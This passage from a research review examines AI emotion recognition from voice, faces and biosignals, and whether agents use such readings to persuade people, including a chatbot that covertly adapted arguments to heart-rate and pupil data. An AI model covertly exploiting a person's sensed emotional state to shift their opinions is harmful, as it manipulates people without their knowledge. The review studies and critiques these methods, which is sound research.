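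A single listener's answer matched the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Taking the most common of the five listeners' answers raised this to 79.1%. Neutral speech was easiest to identify, at 92%, and fear was hardest, at 67%. On the 1,792 clips where all five listeners agreed, they always chose the intended emotion. When the most common answer had only two of the five votes and wasn't tied, it was right less than half the time.

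The researchers then trained small classifiers on the internal representations of existing speech models. The best one identified the intended emotion in 82.5% of clips, averaged over the seven categories. This was well above a single listener's accuracy, though the classifier had been trained on thousands of clips from the same collection. The best result for predicting the listeners' most common answer was 74.6%. The classifiers and the listeners made similar errors, mostly confusing fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness.

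A speaker who wants to convey fear by voice usually succeeds, and software can detect it. Older studies found that listeners can also recognize intended emotions across cultures. In 2001 the psychologists Klaus Scherer, Rainer Banse and Harald Wallbott reported that listeners in nine countries picked the emotion that German actors had intended 66% of the time, even though the actors spoke meaningless sentences. Indonesian listeners had the lowest score, 52%, which was still well above chance.

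In 2010 Disa Sauter and colleagues tested listeners in England and in Himba villages in northern Namibia. Listeners heard a short story about an emotional event, then chose which of two wordless sounds, such as a laugh or a scream, matched it. Each group recognised the other's sounds of anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and amusement above chance. Most other positive sounds, such as those of relief, were not reliably recognised across the two groups.

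Supporters of constructed emotion dispute how much this proves. When Maria Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues let Himba listeners describe such sounds freely in 2014, the answers reflected whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant better than they reflected the intended emotion. Asking listeners to match a story to one of two sounds may therefore have made the task easier than recognising emotion in real life. However, both sides studied sounds that people made on request to convey an emotion, and a customer who is hiding fear is not trying to convey it.

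### Scores on everyday speech

Developers have made the most progress in predicting which emotions listeners will perceive. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent public competition in which 93 teams of speech researchers tested their systems on recordings from MSP-Podcast. One task was to name the emotion in each clip, and the other was to predict ratings on continuous scales.

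The naming task had eight options, including neutral, with 400 test clips of each, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The winning entry, *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models and got 43.2% right. The small classifiers in the Italian study identified the intended emotion nearly twice as often, but on speech in which people acted out a particular emotion.

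Ratings on scales were easier to predict. The system described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) won that task with a CCC of 0.68 for activation, 0.64 for valence and 0.50 for dominance (how weak or strong the speaker seems). Its average over the three was 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the organisers' own system.

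These scores probably slightly overstate how well the software would perform in a working voice agent, which also has to handle ambiguous speech. The organisers excluded any clip from the test if listeners could not agree on it, and such clips make up 19% of the training collection.

Adding a transcript to a sound model helped here as well, raising its agreement in the winners' own trials from 0.70 to 0.73 on valence and from 0.65 to 0.67 on activation. Words may matter more than this modest gain suggests, because a recording also contains the words and a sound model can learn to use them.

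### Tone or transcript

Many voice agents now run on audio language models, which take in sound directly and can answer in speech. In principle, these models can use tone and words together. Several teams have tested whether they do, usually with speech whose tone conflicts with its words.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recordings of actors speaking sentences with no emotional content, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional tones. From the recording alone, five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the correct emotion between 16.5% and 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Adding the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 34.9% to 41.7%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, from 34.0% to 19.8%. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, no model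 exceeded 23%.

Those models are old, but newer ones have shown a similar weakness in more lifelike tests. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, in simulated phone calls. In one, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who said everything was fine while crying. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. When they played a bank's fraud officer, they approved a transfer in 19 of 20 runs even though the person authorising it sounded frightened. They also signed up a sarcastic volunteer every time, although they had been instructed to check whether the caller's agreement was genuine.

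Three of the four systems did not act on the crying, fear or sarcasm, even though they could usually identify it when the researchers played the caller's opening line and asked about it directly. A further instruction not to rely on words alone if the voice suggested pressure helped in the bank scenario, where the systems then referred 15 of 20 frightened callers to other staff. But with a similar instruction, they kept the line open for the crying caller in only 1 of 20 runs.

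The experiment covers three situations with synthetic voices, so it cannot show how often these systems would ignore a real caller's tone. It does show that a model can recognise emotion well in a test but fail to use that ability when making decisions as an agent. An agent that enrols a sarcastic caller is also much less capable than the persuader Rosenberg fears, which would notice the sarcasm and adjust its approach.

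A larger test came from the research arm of Hume AI, which sells voice AI and so has an interest in the subject. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, had people rate the replies of 15 voice systems to emotionally ambiguous callers. For some scenarios, the researchers gave each system either the recording or only its transcript, so any improvement with the recording had to come from the voice. They found that some systems relied largely on the words.

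Adding sound can even lower accuracy. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on transcripts with and without the recordings. On scripted sentences that spelled out an emotion, the recordings raised accuracy from 81.4% to 90.7% with one prompt and from 84.7% to 87.3% with another. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, they lowered it from 60.6% to 54.0% with the first prompt and from 59.7% to 58.0% with the second. The emotion in these clips often depends on earlier dialogue, but the model received each line on its own. The model also made more mistakes when tone and words pointed to different emotions.

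### Why audio models neglect tone

Information about tone usually gets into the model. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of the models' sound-processing part identified the style 82% to 85% of the time. When the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers were right only 20%, 23% and 54% of the time. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) likewise found that in three of four audio models, emotional tone was detectable in the data that the sound-processing part passes to the language model.

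Qwen2.5-Omni, the model that scored 54%, recognised 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech. Koduru and colleagues attribute its lead to being trained to produce speech as well as text, which encouraged it to keep track of how speech sounds. An older model with very similar components, trained to produce only text, scored 20%. This comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that developers could fix much of the problem. Whispering and laughter are also the easy cases, and Qwen2.5-Omni recognised only 30% of sad speech. It also did worse in the test by Chen and colleagues once it had a transcript.

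Better training could thus teach an audio model to act on what it detects. But developers would also need to train on speakers' self-reports to close the gap on MuSE between how excited people sound and how excited they say they feel.

In the meantime, an operator who wants an agent to respond to tone could run separate emotion software on the voice and pass the result to the language model as text. Language models may rely too heavily on such text. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, paired recordings with text that contradicted the voice, for example by describing a female speaker as male. On average, the open models they tested followed the text 78% of the time. In the model they examined most closely, a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the internal states with no errors, yet the model still gave the answer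 in the text. If the emotion software wrongly labelled a frightened caller "calm", an agent built this way might well follow the label rather than the voice.

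## An experiment with a chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size

The tests on faces and voices measured how well a machine's readings match what people feel, but they did not show whether such readings help an agent persuade. Wei and colleagues at Adelaide University ran the most direct test of this so far. Their chatbot argued against people's opinions, and it received live readings of their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations but not in others.

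### Four conversations in a headset

The team recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through university channels. Each participant rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media, then picked four topics on which they held a clear position. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, argued the opposite position in messages of at most two sentences. Seventeen people talked to it in Mandarin and seven in English.

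Participants spoke with the chatbot for six to eight minutes per conversation in a plain virtual-reality setting. The researchers left out an avatar because people react socially to a face or body, which would have affected their judgement of the arguments. After each conversation, participants rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and rated the topic again.

The headset had a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras, so participants wore the same equipment whether or not the readings reached the chatbot. Participants first had two conversations without knowing about the sensing, one with it on and one with it off, in varying order. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. They had two more conversations, again one with sensing and one without. The disclosure always came at this midpoint because participants could not unlearn it.

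### What the model received

In each turn, the software recorded the participant's heart rate and the diameter of each pupil from when the chatbot's message appeared until the participant submitted a reply. It then gave the model the standard deviation of each measurement over that time, along with the participant's resting averages.

A standard deviation measures how much a reading varies, but not in which direction. A heart rate that rises steadily from 70 to 80 beats a minute has the same standard deviation as one that falls steadily from 80 to 70. The paper does not list the average for the turn among the model's inputs, so its inputs apparently did not show whether a heart was beating faster or slower than at rest.

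In the sensing condition, the prompt also told the model to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other condition, the researchers removed both the numbers and these instructions.

The team had chosen the standard deviation in a preliminary evaluation. Five people supplied 63 utterances, each paired with an elevated heart rate and a self-reported emotion, and the team generated replies using five ways of presenting the signals. Four researchers in human-computer interaction then picked the best match for each utterance. Replies based on the standard deviation received 153 of the 252 votes. The team therefore chose the format because experts found its replies fitting, and nobody had tested which format best predicted what a person felt or would do.

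### Ratings and opinions

| Outcome | Effect of sensing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness, before disclosure | +1.42 points | 0.66 to 2.17 |
| Perceived persuasiveness, after disclosure | +0.33 points | −0.11 to 0.78 |
| Attitude change towards the chatbot, all conversations | +0.57 points | 0.06 to 1.07 |
| Odds of any movement towards the chatbot, all conversations | 3.20 times as high | 1.50 to 6.80 |

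While the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 2.33 on average without sensing and 3.75 with it. This difference of 1.42 points is large, and adjusting for the order of the conversations only reduced it to 1.34. However, 3.75 is still below the middle of the scale, so participants found even the sensing chatbot only moderately persuasive.

Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). That is about twice as often, although the odds ratio of 3.20 sounds like more. In six conversations of each kind, participants moved further away from the chatbot's position. (The researchers left out three conversations that began at the neutral midpoint, where there was no opposing side to move towards.)

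Some of this movement would have happened without persuasion. People had chosen topics on which they held clear views, and someone who starts at 7 can only stay there or move down. This applies equally with and without sensing, so it does not explain the gap between 53% and 26%.

The evidence on attitudes is even weaker than the evidence on ratings. The interval for the attitude effect almost reaches zero, and the statistical method tends to make intervals slightly too narrow with only 24 participants unless the analyst corrects for this. The researchers also combined conversations from before and after disclosure because they found no clear sign that the effect differed between the two halves (p = 0.20), but a study this small could easily miss such a difference. The 0.57-point estimate is therefore for sensing in general and does not isolate the effect of hidden sensing on opinions.

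Participants also re-rated their opinions straight after talking to the chatbot, and Wei and colleagues did no follow-up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations without sensing. People also might not act on their new opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that, among 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In its second study, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

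### After participants learned about the sensing

Ratings of persuasiveness fell sharply at the midpoint. Averaged over conversations with and without sensing, they rose from 2.84 in the first conversation to 3.24 in the second, then dropped to 1.96 in the third and stayed near there. But participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much in the second half as in the first.

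*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) offers one explanation. It proposes that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. People use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts, and it shapes their view of both the seller and the product. For example, a shopper who learns that a shop assistant compliments everyone may think less of the assistant but still want the coat. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes how the model began with advertising and selling and has since spread to many other fields.

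The persuasiveness rating in the experiment was a judgement of the chatbot, while the attitude rating was about a topic such as AI-generated art. Learning that the chatbot reads your pulse is a reason to rate it lower, but not to think its argument about art is wrong. People would also find it hard to correct for an influence they cannot identify. One participant knew about the biosignals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

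Other research gives this explanation some support. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which labels on synthetic social-media posts changed what people believed about AI's involvement but hardly changed how they engaged with the posts. However, they also cite research on forewarning that counts against the explanation, because a warning can lead people to prepare counterarguments. If that had happened here, participants' opinions should also have moved less after disclosure.

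The experiment cannot settle this, because participants were always told about the sensing at the midpoint of the session. The fall was sudden, so gradual tiredness is an unlikely cause. Learning about the sensing does not seem to have upset participants, since their negative feelings declined slowly over the session, with no jump at the midpoint. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone recognised a persuasion tactic. A better test would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the sensing at the start.

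The advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 after disclosure, but the reason is unclear. Disclosure may have protected people from the effect of sensing, or it may have made them rate every conversation so low that the effect no longer showed. The average rating after disclosure was about 2 on a scale that starts at 1, which left little room for one chatbot to score lower than another.

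If the pattern holds up, telling people about emotion recognition, as the EU AI Act requires, might lower their opinion of an agent without reducing its influence on them, so a notice alone would be a weak safeguard. Wei and colleagues suggest a permanent indicator that shows when an agent is using sensed data, a log of which signals the model received, and a way to switch off the adaptation without losing the service. They say that switching it off should remove the instructions to adapt as well as the data.

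### The numbers, the instruction or the style

One version of the chatbot received both the readings and an instruction to infer the listener's state and adapt to it, while the other received neither. A model told to consider its listener and choose a suitable tone may argue better even if the readings are uninformative.

The chatbot asked questions less often with sensing. On average, 67.9% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 91.9% without sensing. Conversations with sensing were also 0.77 turns shorter on average, though the length of the replies did not differ reliably. In one conversation without sensing, the chatbot asked whether the value of art is limited to human creation, then asked a second question. In one with sensing, it stated that AI tools weaken students' independent learning and explained why.

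Participants may have preferred a chatbot that made its case to one that kept answering with questions. Wei and colleagues don't rule this out, but researchers could easily test it by telling a chatbot without a sensor to ask fewer questions and measuring how much its ratings rise. If they rose by 1.4 points, one extra line in the prompt could have produced the whole gain.

A second part of the preliminary evaluation did separate the effect of the data from that of the instruction. Four judges looked for signs that each reply adapted to the person's emotion, without knowing how the team had produced it.

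| What the model received | Replies judged to adapt to emotion |
|---|---|
| Data and instruction | 99.6% |
| Instruction alone | 15.1% |
| Data alone | 2.8% |
| Neither | 7.1% |

These results show that GPT-4 Turbo used the numbers, and that the instruction alone did not make most replies look emotionally adapted. They do not show that the numbers had to be the person's real measurements. Invented numbers might have worked just as well, because they would also have given the model something to infer a state from. If the prompt reports large swings in heart rate, the model can infer that the person is tense and write a reassuring reply, even if the numbers came from someone else.

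The judges were also looking for emotional adaptation rather than persuasiveness. The instruction might have made the chatbot more direct without making it seem more attentive to feelings. The 15.1% is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the instruction alone would have been.

### A control with someone else's heartbeat

A sham signal would test whether the live readings affect persuasion. Two versions of the chatbot would get the same instruction and the same format of data, but one would receive the participant's live readings and the other a recording from a different conversation. Any difference in persuasion would then have to come from the information in the live readings. A third version, given the instruction but no data, would show the effect of the instruction alone.

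Researchers who study biofeedback, in which people watch or feel a display of their own bodily signals, have long used such controls. *Exploring Biofeedback with a Tangible Interface Designed for Relaxation* (2018) tested a device that guides breathing. The device adjusted its pace to heart rate for some participants and kept a fixed pace for others, to learn whether measuring the body mattered. People might relax merely because the device was new.

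*The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025) shows why participants' own impressions are not enough to tell real feedback from sham. Participants received feedback that was supposed to reflect their brain activity, but some received a sham, and neither they nor the experimenters knew who did. Afterwards, both groups felt about equally in control of the feedback and were about equally likely to suspect that it was random.

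A chatbot study could hide sham readings more easily, because participants never see the data. A fixed value, like the constant breathing pace, would be a poor choice because the model would detect that it never changed. Readings from a different conversation with the same person would be better, because their range is realistic for that person and only their timing is wrong.

The conversation held after disclosure but without sensing looks a little like a sham condition, since participants believed the chatbot was reading their signals when it received none. It controls for participants' expectations but not for how the model behaves when it has numbers in its prompt.

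A proper test would need more people. For an experiment in which everyone tries both versions, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly 7.84/*d*², where *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. In Wei and colleagues' study, the difference in hidden ratings had a *d* of 0.79. If half of that came from the information in the readings, a comparison of live and sham signals would need about 50 participants:

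7.84 / 0.395² ≈ 50.

If only a quarter did, it would need about 200. Small studies that find an effect tend to overstate its size, so these numbers may be too low.

A regulator has more reason than an operator to care which part of the package works, since an operator might care only that it sells. If sham readings persuade as well as live ones, a ban on sensors would not make the chatbot less persuasive.

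### What a heartbeat or a pupil can reveal

Live readings can work better than sham ones only if they carry usable information. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that tried to evoke an emotion and measured the body's response. On average, heart rate rose by 0.52 standard deviations in anger, 0.49 in fear, 0.36 in sadness and 0.33 in happiness. The changes in disgust (0.07) and in neutral conditions (0.21) were not clearly different from zero.

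A faster heart rate is therefore some evidence that a person feels an emotion, but poor evidence of which one. Anger and fear have almost the same effect on heart rate, as do sadness and happiness. If responses are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen angry person will show a larger rise in heart rate than a randomly chosen happy person only about 55% of the time.

Combining several measures did not help much. Siegel and colleagues trained an algorithm to sort cases into six emotion categories using the whole pattern of bodily responses, such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating. It was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5%. A program that always answered "anger" would have scored 31.1%, because 75 of the cases were anger. However, most studies had recorded only a few of the measures and the researchers had to estimate the missing ones, so better data might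 reveal patterns that this analysis could not.

People who think each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern can cite a review of 134 studies by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, a paper on the kind of optical pulse sensor in Wei and colleagues' headset, reports that Kreibig found that in most studies of anger, heart rate rose and varied less from beat to beat. Siegel and colleagues also found the rise, but their average for variability (−0.18) was too uncertain to confirm a fall. Even if anger always produced the same response, that response would not identify anger if fear produced it too.

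*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* says that pupil dilation reflects activation more than valence, so a wide pupil could mean delight or alarm. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that pupils also widen when people think hard, as they often do in a debate. The same paper treats heart rate as a sign of valence, which fits badly with Siegel and colleagues' finding that heart rate rises almost equally in sadness and happiness.

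Wei and colleagues' setting also added some noise to the readings. Every turn included a spoken reply, and talking changes a person's breathing, which changes their heart rate. A flashing red light showed participants how much of their 50 seconds was left. Both the light and the time pressure could have changed the readings independently of the argument.

A system could in principle learn what a particular person's signals mean, but that may take a lot of data because the link between signals and emotions varies within people as well as between them. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* followed people in daily life and found that the same person used one emotion word for several bodily patterns, and several words for one pattern.

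A mislabeled reading can still help a system persuade if the developer has trained it on which readings came before a change of mind. GPT-4 Turbo had no such training here, so it had to guess from general knowledge what a standard deviation in pupil size implied. Other explanations, such as a more direct style, are therefore at least as plausible as a real gain from the heart rate and pupil data.

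### Earlier work on persuasion and the body

*Communication and Persuasion Technology* had already proposed in 2006 that future systems could sense a person's emotion from heart-rate variability and voice pitch, then choose a persuasion strategy to match it. Its two experiments tested these measures of emotion but did not test persuasion.

The psychologist Hanne Spelt and colleagues at Philips Research and Eindhoven University of Technology later studied the link more closely. In *Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles* (2022), Spelt, Westerink and colleagues measured bodily responses to persuasive messages and noted how little was known about the relationship. A companion review, *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology* (2022), proposed "bio-cybernetic loops" in which a system keeps adjusting to a user's bodily signals. The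 review proposed them for helpful technology, such as programs that support a change of habits, but Rosenberg fears the same kind of loop.

The group's most useful result for judging Wei and colleagues' experiment comes from *Exploring physiologic reactions to persuasive information* (Spelt, Asta and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 70 people with medium or high meat consumption a video meant to persuade them to eat less meat. Afterwards, participants had stronger intentions to cut down. Their physiological activation was higher during the video, most of all in people whose motives fitted its message least.

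In this study, a stronger response was more typical of people who were further from agreeing, so a rise in a customer's activation may not mean that an agent's argument is working. This finding doesn't show whether such people also change their minds more, which an agent would need to know before deciding whether to keep arguing or back off.

Sending body signals to a language model is now easy. Gellisch and Burr (2025), in *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, streamed heart-rate variability from a chest strap to GPT-4, with an update every five seconds. In a demonstration, the heart rate was 58 beats a minute after an easy question and 65 after a hard one. The ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in heart rate, a common index of stress, fell from 1.30 to 0.49, although it would be expected to rise. A model using the standard interpretation would have classed the hard question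 as relaxing. During about two hours of final testing, GPT-4 also once produced made-up values instead of fetching the live data. The developers fixed the fault, but it shows how an agent could accidentally adapt to a sham signal.

Gellisch and Burr did not test persuasion, and no research group appears to have repeated Wei and colleagues' experiment yet. *Exploratory Study of Autonomic Synchrony and Subjective Opinion Change* (Ciminaghi and Balconi, 2026) recorded heart activity in people trying to persuade each other. How much their heart activity converged depended on whether they agreed about how much opinions had changed. The study involved only pairs of humans, and no AI read the signals. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model by now. A current model might make better use of the same measurements, or argue so well without them that they add less.

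It also seems that no one has published a similar experiment with faces or voices, in which a chatbot tries to change people's opinions with and without live readings of their expression or tone. That experiment would matter most in practice, because cameras and microphones are far more common than headsets that measure pupils.

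## Agents that copy or respond to a person's expressions

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested a virtual agent that copied its listeners' head movements while it argued a case. The control agent's head moved just as naturally, but its movements came from a recording of someone else. The later heart-rate experiment lacked this kind of sham signal.

### A four-second echo

People tend to think better of someone who copies their gestures or posture, even if they do not notice the copying. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect. *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) describes how Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee of Stanford University tested whether software could produce it. Sixty-nine students wore a virtual-reality helmet and watched the head and shoulders of an agent as it spoke for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. The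 agent repeated half the students' own head movements four seconds later, while for the other half it repeated the previous participant's movements.

Students rated the copying agent as more persuasive and more likeable. *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2007) reports that the copying agent's listeners were also more likely to agree with its argument. Attention may partly explain these results. According to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), students in the control group sometimes turned so far that they could no longer see the agent, while on average those in the copying group did not.

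The software measured how far the listener's head nodded, turned and tilted, then applied the same angles to the agent after a delay. This required no emotion label or theory of emotion. The loop was much simpler than the one Rosenberg fears, because the agent never checked whether the listener was being persuaded and its speech was fixed from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a live signal can help a persuader even when the argument stays the same, but it does not show that an agent can use such a signal to choose better arguments.

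Eight students noticed the copying, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Only students in the copying group could notice it, so the exclusions removed nearly a quarter of that group and nobody from the other. If people who catch an agent copying them like it less, leaving them out makes copying look more effective than it would be for a company, whose customers would include people who noticed.

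### Attempts to repeat the effect

*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) reports two experiments in which people and an avatar took turns describing photographs. The avatar either mirrored the person's head and upper-body movements or replayed the movements of someone from a pilot study. In the first experiment, 50 people reported slightly more rapport with the avatar that copied them (p = 0.02), but no more trust, similarity or closeness. With so many outcomes tested, one p-value this low could easily occur by chance.

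The second experiment was a stricter test because the researchers registered their analysis in advance. Forty people each met four avatars, two of which copied them. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. Participants also walked through a virtual maze in which the avatars offered advice, and they followed it about 63% of the time whether or not the avatar had copied them. The researchers calculated that the experiment had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first experiment's effect on rapport, but it could have missed a smaller one. Hale and Hamilton also review work by other teams, including one that used the Stanford method with two different avatars and found that copying increased liking and trust for only one of them.

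The direction of the copying matters too. If a listener tilts to her left, an agent facing her can tilt towards the same side of the room, as a mirror would, or towards its own left. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* (Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues, 2020) compared both versions with a replay of the previous participant's movements, while 117 people each talked with a virtual man about groceries. The planned analysis found no significant advantage for mirroring over the replay (p = 0.20), although some analyses added afterwards did. Copying in the other direction, which uses the same sensor data, lowered people's opinion of the agent (p = 0.04).

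None of these later agents argued for anything, so the studies tested whether copying makes people like or trust an agent and left the original persuasion result mostly untested. Their results still make it less likely that copying is a dependable way to persuade people, since its most obvious routes to persuasion are liking and trust. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent to increase synchronization* reports similarly mixed results. People felt more comfortable with a copying agent on one question out of three, and were no more willing to meet it again.

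Copying also has to go unnoticed, which limits how closely an agent can follow a person. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying at a delay of one second, but only 1 of 26 did at three seconds. In their second, 8 of 48 noticed it even at three seconds. People seem to like mirrored movements best, but Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, found that people spotted mirrored head movements more often than movements copied in other ways. In another of their experiments, participants had to tell a human partner from a computer. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance and tended to mistake it for the human.

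### Copied faces and copied words

Those agents read from scripts or recordings. *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mimicry still adds anything when an agent uses a language model to hold a real conversation. Its virtual counsellor ran on GPT-4o mini and asked 20 people moderately personal questions. In some conversations it mirrored their smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouches after two to four seconds. The researchers separately varied its wording, so that one version acknowledged feelings and referred to details of what the person had said, while the other kept to neutral, professional language.

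Attentive wording raised the counsellor's average empathy score, a sum of 12 ratings, from 44.4 to 51.3 (p = 0.013). Mirroring raised it from 46.5 to 49.2, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.27), but with only 20 participants, the experiment could not rule out a modest benefit from mirroring. There were hints that mirroring made the counsellor seem more human (p = 0.052), though one participant found the counsellor's head movement "a bit eerie".

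Among the eight women, those the counsellor mirrored for longer gave it higher ratings. This is poor evidence that mirroring works, because the counsellor could only mirror what people did. Someone who had warmed to it would probably smile more and so trigger more mirroring.

An agent can copy a person's words without any sensor. Bailenson and Yee (2007) cite a field study in which waiters who repeated customers' orders received larger tips than waiters who did not. *The spillover effect of mimicry* (2024) found that copying people's words also made them more generous towards a third party, but less so than earlier research had assumed. In its two field experiments, with 460 people in all, the experimenter either copied people's words or behaved naturally. This was a fairer comparison than in many older studies, which told an assistant not to copy at all. As Casasanto and colleagues point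 out, that instruction can make the assistant seem unnaturally stiff, and so make copying look more effective than it is. A text chatbot can repeat a customer's phrases as easily as a waiter can, so its operator may benefit from mimicry too.

### A partner's face in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the mimicry experiments, the machine itself used the readings of a person's expressions. Software can also pass such readings to another person. Oudah and Wooders (2026), in *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, had 172 students play the Prisoner's Dilemma in fixed pairs. In each round, both players simultaneously chose whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 60 points each if both cooperated and 20 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other nothing. The game lasted at least 30 rounds, with a 10% chance of ending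 after each further round.

AFFDEX, the facial-analysis program described earlier, read the faces of half of the players through a webcam. The partner's screen showed a simple cartoon face with the player's highest-scoring emotion if it scored above 60 out of 100, and a neutral face otherwise. The software also recorded the other players' faces but did not show them to anyone.

The paper gives the cooperation rates only in a chart, but its statistical model implies that a typical player cooperated in about 67% of rounds without the cartoon and 76% with it. The cartoon made little difference after a round in which both players had cooperated, but after someone had defected, players who could see it were more likely to return to cooperation. The partner's last move predicted a player's next choice far better than the partner's expression did.

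The difference is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The model lists 86 player identities for 172 people, apparently because it treated one player from each condition as the same person. That makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Given how much players differed, the standard error of the effect should be at least

√(2.04/86 + 2.04/86) ≈ 0.22,

where 2.04 is the model's estimate of the variance between players. The paper reports 0.07. An effect of 0.47 (in log-odds, the model's units) would then be only about twice its standard error, and the true uncertainty is larger still because partners influence each other. The researchers also ran the two conditions about five months apart, so something else about the students may have differed.

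Even if the effect is real, it might not depend on accurate readings. Players with the cartoon could see their partner and knew that their partner could see them, and either of these facts could encourage cooperation. Comparing the live cartoon with one that replayed a stranger's expressions would have tested whether the partner's live expressions mattered.

The two players also had equal access to each other's expressions, and each decided how to respond. The software had no stake in the outcome, and both players earned more when both cooperated. Rosenberg points out that a persuasive agent gives nothing genuine in return. It can also use the reading against the person who supplied it. In the same game, an agent that read a smile as a sign of coming cooperation could defect in that round and collect 80 points instead of 60. The experiment is therefore evidence that a displayed emotion can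 change behaviour, but not that a machine gains influence over people by reading their emotions.

### Systems that adapt to a detected emotion

In other experiments, a machine receives the emotion reading and chooses its own response. Most of these experiments measure something other than persuasion, but they show what adapting to the reading adds and how hard that effect is to isolate.

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) introduces a language model that can change its explanation halfway through an answer. Software scores webcam video of the reader's face for seven expressions and uses the scores to estimate whether the reader is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. When the evidence for one state persists, the system switches to a different style at the next sentence, such as a concrete example for a confused reader or a summary for a bored one. Twenty people used it and two systems that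 did not adapt, Llama-3 and GPT-4o, to learn distinctions between easily confused concepts.

People spent 21% less time on the conversation with Aura than with these systems. Their self-rated gain in understanding was also larger with Aura than with Llama-3. The researchers calculated this gain as (after − before) / (7 − before), so someone who moved from 3 to 5 on the seven-point scale gained half of what was possible.

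Neither comparison separates the effect of the camera from the effect of the styles it triggered. Examples and summaries may help readers whenever they appear, and a version of Aura that responded to another reader's face could test this. Aura's policy for choosing styles also came from conversations generated by GPT-4o, not from records of what had helped real people. That makes good results more impressive in one way, but nobody had first checked whether examples help people who look confused.

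A tutoring program that responded to students' emotions had mixed effects on learning. In 2010 Sidney D'Mello, Art Graesser and colleagues compared a version that detected boredom, confusion and frustration and responded with encouragement to one that did neither. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the adaptive version in the second session, but not in the first. Students who knew more did not benefit. An agent that adapts to emotion may thus help some people at some times and distract others.

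Research on robots has found something similar. In 2012 Iolanda Leite and colleagues studied 40 schoolchildren who played chess with a robot. Some played with a version that recognised and responded to some of their feelings, and others with a more neutral one. The children saw the responsive robot more favourably, but the researchers warned that badly chosen empathy could have the opposite effect. The study again tested how people view a machine, not whether it can change their minds.

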